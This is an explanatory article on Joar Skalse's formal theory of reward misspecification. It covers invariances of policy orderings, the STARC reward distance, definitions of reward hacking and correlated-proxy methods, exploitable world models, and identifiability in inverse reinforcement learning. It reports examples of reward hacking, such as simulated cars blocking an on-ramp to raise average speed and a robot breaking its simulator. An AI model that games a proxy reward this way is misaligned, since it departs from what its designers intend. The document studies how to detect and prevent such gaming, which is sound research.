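# Joar Skalse's formal theory of reward hacking, misspecification and reward identifiability

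## Reward functions, policies and how two rewards are compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step the system takes. This rule is easy to write down for chess, but nobody knows how to write it for most tasks that people care about. The system therefore optimises a substitute, called the proxy reward, that someone specified by hand or a program learned from human data. The reward that captures what people want is called the true reward. This raises the questions of when optimising the proxy goes wrong and whether data about people can yield a good enough proxy.

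Joar Skalse worked on these questions mostly during a doctorate in computer science at Oxford under Alessandro Abate, and relied more on definitions and proofs than on experiments. The main papers date from 2022 to 2025. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) is about how much various kinds of data can reveal about a reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which Skalse wrote with David Krueger and two others, is about when optimising a proxy can lower the true reward. Skalse and Abate then studied how wrong assumptions about human behaviour distort a learned reward, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues developed a way to measure how far apart two rewards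 are. Jacek Karwowski and Lukas Fluri led later papers, with Skalse as a coauthor, on what happens as a system optimises an imperfect reward harder, and on learned rewards that fit their training data well but still mislead. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Skalse and Abate, combines four of the papers into one long paper. Skalse's thesis (2025) has the same title and covers nearly the same ground.

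In February 2025 Skalse presented all this as a single research programme in a sequence of forum posts, *The Theoretical Foundations of Reward Learning*. The opening post, *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), lists the programme's questions roughly in the order in which they depend on each other. The first is what language people should use to state goals to a machine. Skalse mostly uses reward functions, the usual choice, but grants that other languages may turn out better. The next questions are how similar two goals must be before one can safely stand in for the other, how to measure that similarity, and what happens when it is low. With those answers, one can ask whether a given learning method arrives at a good reward, and how much worse it does if its assumptions about people are somewhat wrong. The last question is how to optimise a reward known to be slightly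 wrong.

### Environments, policies and value

Skalse's theory uses the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. Its environment has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from a state s through an action a to a next state s′. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Skalse's theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and that every state is reachable.

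The value of a policy, J(π), is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from following it, where the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. A reward function's policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by their value under that function. A reward is trivial if every policy has the same value under it. Regret is the true value lost by following one policy rather than a better one.

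Ordinary reinforcement learning learns a policy from a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, such as a person's driving. To do this, it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards give rise to behaviour.

Most of the proofs rest on a change of description. In place of the rule that a policy follows, take the tally of where it goes. The occupancy measure η of a policy has one entry for each transition, and the entry is the expected number of times that the policy makes that transition, with a visit at time t counting γ^t. If one writes the reward function as a list of numbers in the same order, then multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the value:

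J(π) = η · R

This is the expected discounted sum with its terms grouped by transition instead of by time. Suppose there is one state, two actions and γ = 0.9. The discount weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10, so a policy that takes the first action 70 per cent of the time has occupancy measure (7, 3). The policy's value is 7 if the reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second.

This form is useful because η depends only on the policy and the environment, R depends only on what someone wants, and value is linear in each. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, so questions about infinitely many policies become questions about geometry. A reward function defines a direction in the same space, and one policy beats another if its occupancy measure lies further along that direction.

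### Rewards that rank every policy alike

Different reward functions can have the same policy ordering in an environment, which makes them equivalent for choosing between policies there. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a theorem that this happens if and only if the reward functions differ by any combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

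Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same constant c > 0. This multiplies every policy's value by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential shaping goes back to Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell in 1999. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. Discounting multiplies that loss by γ, so the two terms cancel, and only the −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's expected return therefore falls by the same amount, the average of Φ over starting states, and the ordering of policies does not change. Skalse notes in the thesis that adding a constant c to all rewards is a special case, with Φ(s) = c/(γ − 1) for every state.

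S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 in both cases, S′-redistribution can change the rewards to 2 and 0, or to 100 and −98. Transitions that cannot happen can have any reward. Unlike the other two changes, S′-redistribution depends on τ, so two rewards that are interchangeable in one environment may not be in another with different transition probabilities.

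It is easy to check that these changes preserve the ordering. The harder half of the theorem is that no other changes do, and its proof relies on linearity. The occupancy measures fill out a region with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Two linear functions can rank the points of such a region identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So after rescaling, the two rewards can differ only by a trivial reward, meaning one that can be added without changing the ranking. A reward function has |S|·|A|·|S| entries, and the trivial rewards make up all but |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions of that space. Skalse shows that potential shaping accounts for |S| of the trivial dimensions and S′-redistribution for the other |S||A|(|S| − 1), with no overlap.

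With ten states and four actions, a reward function is a list of 400 numbers. Shaping accounts for 10 of these 400 dimensions and redistribution for 360, so only 30 affect how policies rank.

### The STARC distance

A learned reward will almost never order policies exactly right, so we need a way to measure how far off it is. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two rewards' values, is a poor measure of this. Multiplying a reward by a million moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

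STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, first strips out whatever has no effect on the ordering and only then measures. It has three steps.

1. Canonicalise. A linear function c maps each reward to a single representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Normalise. Divide the result by its length, so that scale drops out. Trivial rewards have become zero by this point and stay zero.
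3. Measure the distance between the two results.

There is some freedom at each step. One choice for the first step is the shortest representative, which one gets by orthogonal projection. Another is easier to estimate in large environments. Fix any policy, let V(s) be its value when it starts from state s, and set

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average runs over next states S′. The averaging wipes out any redistribution. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the V terms undo it. Skalse and Abate take as their standard version the shortest representative, ordinary length, and half the ordinary distance, which makes the result run from 0 to 1.

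In the one-state environment with two actions, there is only one possible next state, so there is nothing to redistribute, and potential shaping can only add the same constant to both actions' rewards. Canonicalising therefore means subtracting the average. The rewards (1, 0) and (10, 9) are √(81 + 81), or about 12.7, apart in ordinary distance. Subtracting averages turns both into (0.5, −0.5), so their STARC distance is 0. This is correct because both rewards give the first action exactly 1 more per step than the second. The rewards (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are only about 0.014 apart in ordinary distance. Canonicalising gives (0.005, −0.005) and (−0.005, 0.005), and normalising scales these to about (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are 2 apart. The STARC distance is half of that, 1, which is the maximum, and a policy that is optimal for one of these rewards is the worst possible under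 the other.

With two actions, a pair of non-trivial rewards can only fully agree or fully disagree, but with three they can partly agree. Let the true reward be (1, 0.9, 0) and the proxy (0.9, 1, 0), so that the proxy swaps the order of the two good actions. The STARC distance between the two rewards is about 0.09. Switching from always taking the first action, which is truly best, to always taking the second, which the proxy rates highest, loses 10 per cent of the range between the best and worst true values. Switching instead to a policy that takes the second action nine times in ten and the third otherwise loses 19 per cent, even though this policy scores the same on the proxy as always taking the first action.

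### What the distance guarantees

That worst move is what the main theorems are about. Write R₁ for the true reward and R₂ for the proxy, and suppose someone swaps policy π₁ for π₂ because the proxy rates π₂ at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that every swap of this kind satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the true value lost. The bracket on the right is the gap between the best and worst values any policy can achieve, so the inequality limits the loss to a fraction of that gap. A small distance guarantees that this fraction is small, whichever policy one starts from and however far the optimisation goes.

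Soundness alone is cheap. A "distance" that equals 1 for any two rewards that are not identical is sound, and useless. Hence the second requirement, completeness: there is a positive constant L such that for any two rewards some swap that the proxy approves loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). A large distance then always means that there is a real loss to be had somewhere. (A side condition sets the distance between two trivial rewards to 0.)

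Every STARC distance is both sound and complete. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances with both properties are at most a fixed multiple of each other, so this definition of regret determines the right distance up to a constant factor. Geometrically, all STARC distances are equivalent to the angle between the two reward directions after projection onto the space in which the occupancy measures lie.

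The theorems guarantee that U and L exist for a given environment, but if U is large, a distance of 0.01 need not mean a loss of 1 per cent. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is demanding, because it counts every swap that is acceptable under the proxy, including swaps that no actual training process would make. A weaker definition might permit a more lenient distance.

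### The earlier distances, EPIC and DARD

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of comparing rewards directly. Until then, researchers had mostly tested a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing what the policy did. This takes a lot of computation and can miss errors. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C to B. The system will choose A whenever it is available, which hides the error. If A becomes unavailable, the system will choose C, even though the user prefers B.

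Their distance, EPIC, also begins with a canonical form:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are independent random draws of states and actions. The extra terms cancel any potential shaping. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over some distribution of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). No transition probabilities enter the canonical form. This was deliberate, because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible once people put the system to use.

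However, EPIC does not remove S′-redistribution, so it can give a positive distance to two rewards with the same policy ordering, which means it is not complete. It is not sound either. For example, two rewards can share enormous values on transitions that can never happen and have opposite signs on all the others. If the distribution of transitions includes the impossible ones, the shared values dominate the correlation and the EPIC distance is near 0, although the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Gleave and colleagues prove a regret bound, but it scales with the length of the whole reward vector, which is enormous in this example, rather than with how much the policies' returns can differ.

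Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, raised a different objection to EPIC. It evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in the training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. Their distance, DARD, instead draws next states from the environment's transition probabilities. They proved no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues found that impossible transitions can still affect the distance. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a circle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones have a positive DARD distance, though every policy is equally good under both.

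EPIC still has one advantage over STARC, which is that its bound holds even in environments nobody has seen yet. STARC's guarantees each apply to a single environment. For the lower bound this is unavoidable, because, as Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out, no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies can do equally well and no error in the reward matters. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this dependence on the environment a meaningful limitation, since one can estimate STARC by sampling from the environment where the reward will be used. This is a good reply when such sampling is possible, but a weaker one for a system that will meet situations its designers did not foresee, which is the case Gleave and colleagues had in mind.

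### Experiments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well different distances track regret. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, drew 49,152 pairs of reward functions, and compared 223 ways of measuring distance. They counted only the loss between optimal policies as regret, which is narrower than the worst case in the theorems. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. STARC with the value-based canonical form reached 0.856 with the same kind of length and distance as EPIC and DARD, and 0.873 when the length and distance both used sums of absolute values instead of squares. Eight of the ten best measures were STARC distances.

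The improvement is consistent and moderate. Part of the gap to EPIC may arise because STARC uses the transition probabilities and EPIC does not, but DARD also uses them and did hardly better than EPIC. The choice of norm mattered a great deal for EPIC, whose canonical form fell to a correlation of 0.052 when combined with a measure based on the largest single entry.

A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions, to which the theorems do not strictly apply. The team used sampling to estimate the distance from the standard reward to four others, on a scale that runs to 2. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the standard reward, 1.26 for a version with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. This is the expected order, but the true distance to the shaped copy is 0. The overestimate probably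 arises because sampling noise enters through absolute values and can only increase the total. Researchers can therefore use estimates like these to rank proxies in large systems, but the estimates are too inflated to use in the regret bound.

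## When optimising a proxy reward can lower the true reward

If a proxy is at a small STARC distance from the true reward, following it can cost only a little. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a stricter standard: raising the proxy should never lower the true reward at all. (The NeurIPS conference proceedings list the paper with "Reward Gaming" in its title.) They call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

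J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. A pair can be unhackable even if a gain on one reward leaves the other unchanged. A trivial reward is therefore unhackable with every other reward, and two rewards with the same policy ordering are unhackable with each other. If there are other unhackable pairs, a proxy could be simpler than the true reward and still safe to optimise.

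### The cleaning robot

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and collects a reward for each room. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the designer forgets the kitchen, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable as long as the robot's policy is deterministic. To increase the proxy reward, the robot has to clean at least one more of the attic and bedroom, which adds at least 1 to the true reward. Leaving the kitchen uncleaned subtracts at most 1, so the true reward can't fall. If the designer forgets the bedroom too, the proxy is [1, 0, 0] and the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 rather than 0), but a lower true reward (1 rather than 2).

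A proxy that rounds off details can also be either hackable or unhackable. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because the kitchen is worth more than the attic and bedroom together.

The true reward [1, 1, 1] and the proxy [1, 1, 0] were unhackable when the robot could not act at random, but they become hackable when it can. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5, it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. If it instead cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, it scores 0.6 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9.

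### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that this happens in every environment. If a set of policies contains an open set, then two reward functions can be unhackable on it only if they order its policies identically or at least one of them is trivial on it. Containing an open set means, roughly, that there is some policy whose action probabilities one can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies meets this condition. (The abstract is looser: it says that one of the two rewards must be constant, which overlooks equivalent pairs.)

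The argument is easiest for non-stationary policies, whose choices can depend on what has happened so far. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy must be best for both, because otherwise the rewards would rank a best policy for one and a best policy for the other in opposite orders. Some policy is likewise worst for both. A non-stationary policy can flip a weighted coin once at the start, then follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the value of this coin-flipping policy under each reward rises linearly from the minimum to the maximum. Every other policy therefore has the same true value as the coin-flipping policy at some λ, and the same proxy value at some possibly different λ. If these are 0.3 for the true reward and 0.5 for the proxy, the coin-flipping policy with λ = 0.4 has a higher true value and a lower proxy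 value than the other policy, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair, the two values of λ must be equal for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies alike.

This argument fails for stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, so the agent cannot act on an earlier coin flip. In a hallway, an agent that flips a coin once between "always go left" and "always go right" reaches one end, but an agent that mixes the action probabilities at each step wanders. For stationary policies, Skalse and colleagues instead use the fact that value is linear in the occupancy measure. They show that an open set of policies corresponds to an open set of occupancy measures, so there is a small ball in which every point is the occupancy measure of some policy. For each reward, the points with the same value as the centre form a flat slice through the ball. If the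 two slices differ, they cut the ball into four wedges, and in two of these the value is higher than at the centre under one reward and lower under the other. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same slice, with the same side better under both rewards. By linearity, the two rewards then rank all policies the same way, including those outside the ball.

The theorem still applies to some sets that leave out policies a competent learner would never end up with, because these sets contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues consider the policies whose value is within ε of the optimum, and the nearly deterministic policies, which take some action in each state with at least a fixed probability below 1. Both sets contain an open set. For example, if one adds a tiny amount of randomness to an optimal policy, the result and all its close neighbours are still within ε of the optimum. The set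 of policies close to some trusted policy also contains an open set.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when considered as a proxy for everything people value. They suggest using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition.

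### Finite sets of policies

The outlook is better for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. According to Theorem 2, every reward function R has a non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually changing R into −R and stopping at the first new tie between policies. There must be such a tie because every strict ranking is reversed by the end, and policy values change continuously, so two policies must tie before their order reverses. At the first new tie, no pair of policies has reversed order yet, so this reward is unhackable with R, but the tie means that it is not equivalent to R.

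The slide has to avoid trivial rewards, and the original theorem has a small error here because it requires only that two of the policies have different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. Without this condition, the theorem fails even for two policies, A and B. If R ranks A above B, any other reward either ranks them the same way and is equivalent to R, ranks them the opposite way and is hackable, or ties them and is trivial. Adding policies whose occupancy measures lie on the same line does not help, since a linear function can only rise, fall or stay constant along it. The paper describes the correction as minor, which seems right.

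Theorem 2 is not very useful in practice, even when it holds. The first tie may come when the reward has barely changed, so the partner may be no simpler than R. Many learning systems also act partly at random, so their policies are outside the finite set.

Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation, simplification. R₂ simplifies R₁ if it reverses no ranking, preserves every tie, and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. For the deterministic robot, [1, 1.5, 2] gives all eight combinations of rooms different values, and [1, 1, 1] simplifies it. Although [1, 1, 0] and [1, 1, 1] are an unhackable pair, [1, 1, 0] does not simplify [1, 1, 1] because it breaks the tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen.

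Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a reward R has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies. If two policies tie under R, they must also tie under any simplification, so each tie imposes a linear constraint. If the constraints leave only one degree of freedom, the only simplification is the trivial one, which sets the reward to zero. If they leave two or more, one can gradually change R into −R while keeping all the existing ties, and the reward at which the first new tie appears is a non-trivial simplification. To count the constraints, group the policies by their value under R and find the number of linearly independent differences between occupancy measures within the groups. The published condition for a non-trivial simplification is that this number is at most the number of linearly independent occupancy measures minus 2.

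This condition also gives the wrong result for two policies, which the 2026 correction does not mention. If A and B have different values, there are no ties to preserve and the two occupancy measures are linearly independent, so the condition, 0 ≤ 2 − 2, holds. But the only simplification gives A and B equal values, which is trivial. The same example contradicts the paper's corollary that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever there are at least two policies and all their values differ.

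The condition has an off-by-one error. The entries of every occupancy measure add up to the same total, so there is always one more independent measure than there are independent differences between measures. As written, the condition therefore holds for every non-trivial reward, although Skalse and colleagues note that some rewards have no non-trivial simplification. Counting independent differences across the whole policy set, instead of independent measures, fixes the error. The corollary must then also assume that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line.

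### Imperfect world models

A system can also go wrong by optimising the right reward with an inaccurate model of its environment. Many systems plan with a world model, a learned approximation of the transition function. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and calls two transition functions exploitable if some policy is better than another under one function but worse under the other. The main result matches Theorem 1. On any policy set that contains an open set, two transition functions are exploitable unless they give the same ordering of policies or one of them makes all policies equally good.

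The proof had to be different because value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. It relies on value being a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If some small change to a policy raises its value under one transition function and lowers it under the other, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite one give two policies that the two transition functions rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in an open set, the smoothness of these functions implies that the two orderings agree on all policies. The argument also covers rewards, so Theorem 1 is a special case.

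However, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has no counterpart to Theorem 2. In one counterexample with three policies, one policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step, and the third always falls in between, whatever the transition probabilities. All transition functions therefore give the same ordering of the policies, so no unexploitable pair with different orderings exists.

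The paper also bounds how large the reversals can be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the world model's transition probabilities are off by at most 1 per cent in total variation, a standard distance between distributions. With γ = 0.9, the bound allows reversals of up to about 0.8, when the highest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, it allows about 50 out of 100. The bound is tight, so a small error in the model can cause large reversals over long horizons.

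### Is the definition too strict?

A single reversal makes a pair hackable, even if the reversal is tiny and a learner is unlikely to encounter it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. It treats a policy with a low proxy value and a high true value as seriously as the opposite case. But a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it matters little if the dishwashing reward gives that policy a low value. Simple policies with low proxy value and high true value are more worrying, because a learner may find them early in training, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and then abandon them as it optimises further.

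Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because it is hard to predict which policies training will produce. One of their examples is a simulated robot that learned to cartwheel and improved so much on earlier results that it broke the simulator. They suggest relaxing the definition either by ignoring reversals that lower the true value by less than some ε, or by weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. The second option requires assumptions about how training proceeds. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

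### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject unhackability as too restrictive and define reward hacking differently. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour the designers expect. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. They therefore start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp to a highway, which raised the average speed but left the cars on the ramp stuck.

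Whether a proxy is hackable in this sense depends on the base policy. Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy cleans each room independently with probability 0.5, for an expected true reward of 1.5. The proxy [1, 1, 0] then has a correlation of about 0.82 with the true reward [1, 1, 1]. Any optimal policy for this proxy cleans both the attic and the bedroom, which earns a true reward of at least 2, so no hacking occurs. If the base policy instead cleans each room with probability 0.8, the correlation is the same but the base policy's expected true reward is 2.4, so a policy that cleans only the attic and bedroom counts as reward hacking.

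This definition makes a positive guarantee possible. Let ΔJ₁ and ΔJ₂ be a policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy value (as averages per step), and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔJ₁/σ₁ ≥ (1/r) · [ΔJ₂/σ₂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy's occupancy measure has moved from that of the base policy. The reasoning is that the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain has variance 1 − r² under the base policy, in standardised units. Moving by χ² can change the average of this part by at most the square root in the formula, so any proxy gain beyond that must reflect a true gain. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² = 4, the bound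 is negative and guarantees no improvement.

Their method, ORPO, maximises the proxy value minus a penalty proportional to √χ². A second neural network estimates the penalty by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Training language models on human feedback usually involves penalising changes in the probabilities of actions, measured by the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss changes that build up over time. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses at each step eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

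They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. In the language-model test, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the penalty strength that worked best.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
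| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every environment, while optimising it with a χ² penalty on occupancy did better in all of them. The penalty closed more than 80 per cent of the gap to training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose environments, but only about 11 per cent in the pandemic environment. Choosing the best penalty strength requires some knowledge of the true reward, which designers normally lack.

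The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that, for any r between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy improves on both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. In those environments, the method can avoid hacking only by giving up available improvements.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that ORPO's worst-case guarantee is weak. They consider every reward with correlation r to the proxy, and maximise the policy's value under the worst of these. Their bound is sharper. In the example with r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, it guarantees a true gain of 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.5. As r approaches 0, their penalty also grows without limit relative to the proxy gain, while ORPO's levels off. They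 report better worst-case returns than ORPO across five environments, though their method is designed to maximise this measure. The method also requires someone to choose r without seeing the true reward.

### Repairing the proxy

Penalties like these work best when the base policy is fairly good. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead use a reference policy, which may be poor, to find and correct errors in the proxy. Their method trains a policy on the proxy, asks people to compare its behaviour with that of the reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. It then repeats these steps with the corrected proxy. The training objective discourages changes where the proxy already matches people's preferences. Elsewhere, it favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising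 the reward of the better one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The corrected proxy is then unhackable in Laidlaw's sense and, for these two policies alone, in the 2022 sense. The proof assumes that people compare every possible pair of runs without making mistakes, and judge each run by how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones.

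In the experiments, the team simulated noisy preferences from the total true reward of each run. In four of the environments in the table (all except the language model), within the allowed number of comparisons, the method matched or beat every alternative, including penalties of the kind Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. It still did so when the reference policy was random. In the glucose environment, however, the true reward eventually fell again when the team trained a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair.

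## What behaviour reveals about a reward, and the cost of a wrong behavioural model

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from what people do, instead of requiring someone to write a proxy and repair it. It can fail because several rewards produce the same behaviour, or because people do not behave as the method's behavioural model assumes.

### Three models of behaviour

Most IRL methods use one of three behavioural models. The simplest is the optimality model, which assumes that in each state s, people take only actions a with the highest Q*(s, a). Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

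The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes, but makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. It uses the softmax formula:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. A higher value of β, the temperature parameter, means fewer mistakes. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the agent chooses it 73 per cent of the time when β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time when β = 3.

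The maximum causal entropy model assumes that an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the bonus is a weight α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The resulting policy also follows a softmax formula, but with a version of Q* that accounts for the agent's future randomness. Skalse and Abate suggest that this captures why people avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes. For example, a traveller might choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections.

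### What behaviour can reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues treat a data source as a function from rewards to data. Rewards that produce the same data form a group, and no amount of data from that source can distinguish them, a limit called partial identifiability. With unlimited data, a learning method can find the right group but may return any reward in it.

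The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the same behaviour give the same result. For instance, if someone only wants an optimal policy, those rewards only need to have the same optimal policies. If the results differ, a rule for choosing among the rewards, such as taking the simplest, cannot guarantee the right result, because any of them could be the true reward.

Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One can see why by taking the logarithm of the ratio of two action probabilities:

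ln(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = β(Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)).

If β is known, the behaviour reveals exactly how much better one action is than another in each state. It does not reveal how good the state itself is, which potential shaping can change, or how an action's expected reward is divided among the possible next states, which redistribution can change. Neither potential shaping nor redistribution affects the policy ordering, so the learned reward ranks all policies correctly in the same environment. The same holds for the maximum causal entropy model.

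Optimal behaviour reveals much less about a reward than Boltzmann-rational behaviour does. Suppose there is one state and three actions, with rewards (1, 0.9, 0) or (1, 0, 0.9). An optimal agent always takes the first action in both cases, although the STARC distance between the two rewards is about 0.82. In general, optimal behaviour determines only the set of optimal policies, and even this requires the agent to take every optimal action some of the time. Otherwise, an observer cannot tell an unused optimal action from a bad one. With a Boltzmann-rational agent, the frequency of each mistake also shows how much worse it is than an optimal action.

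The same is true when people compare pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did and what happened. If their choices follow the softmax formula, with a trajectory's total discounted reward in place of Q*, then comparisons between all possible trajectory fragments determine the reward of every transition that can happen. If people only compare complete trajectories from starting states, their choices leave some potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined.

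Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones, because they show which trajectory is better but not by how much. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C may or may not prefer B to a coin flip between A and C. Error-free comparisons may therefore not be enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes are random. Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

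### Why a learned reward may not transfer

These guarantees apply only in the environment where the behaviour took place. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, each with probability ½. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching one state and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching the other does not change the action's expected reward, so it does not affect behaviour. But if the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 in a new environment, the same change can raise the action's expected reward by 20 (510 − 490). If the amount added and subtracted were 1,000,000, the expected reward would rise by 20,000, which could outweigh everything else in the reward.

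Skalse and colleagues prove that this effect has no limit. One can choose any expected reward in the new environment for each action whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments, and some redistribution will produce exactly all of those expected rewards while being invisible in the old environment.

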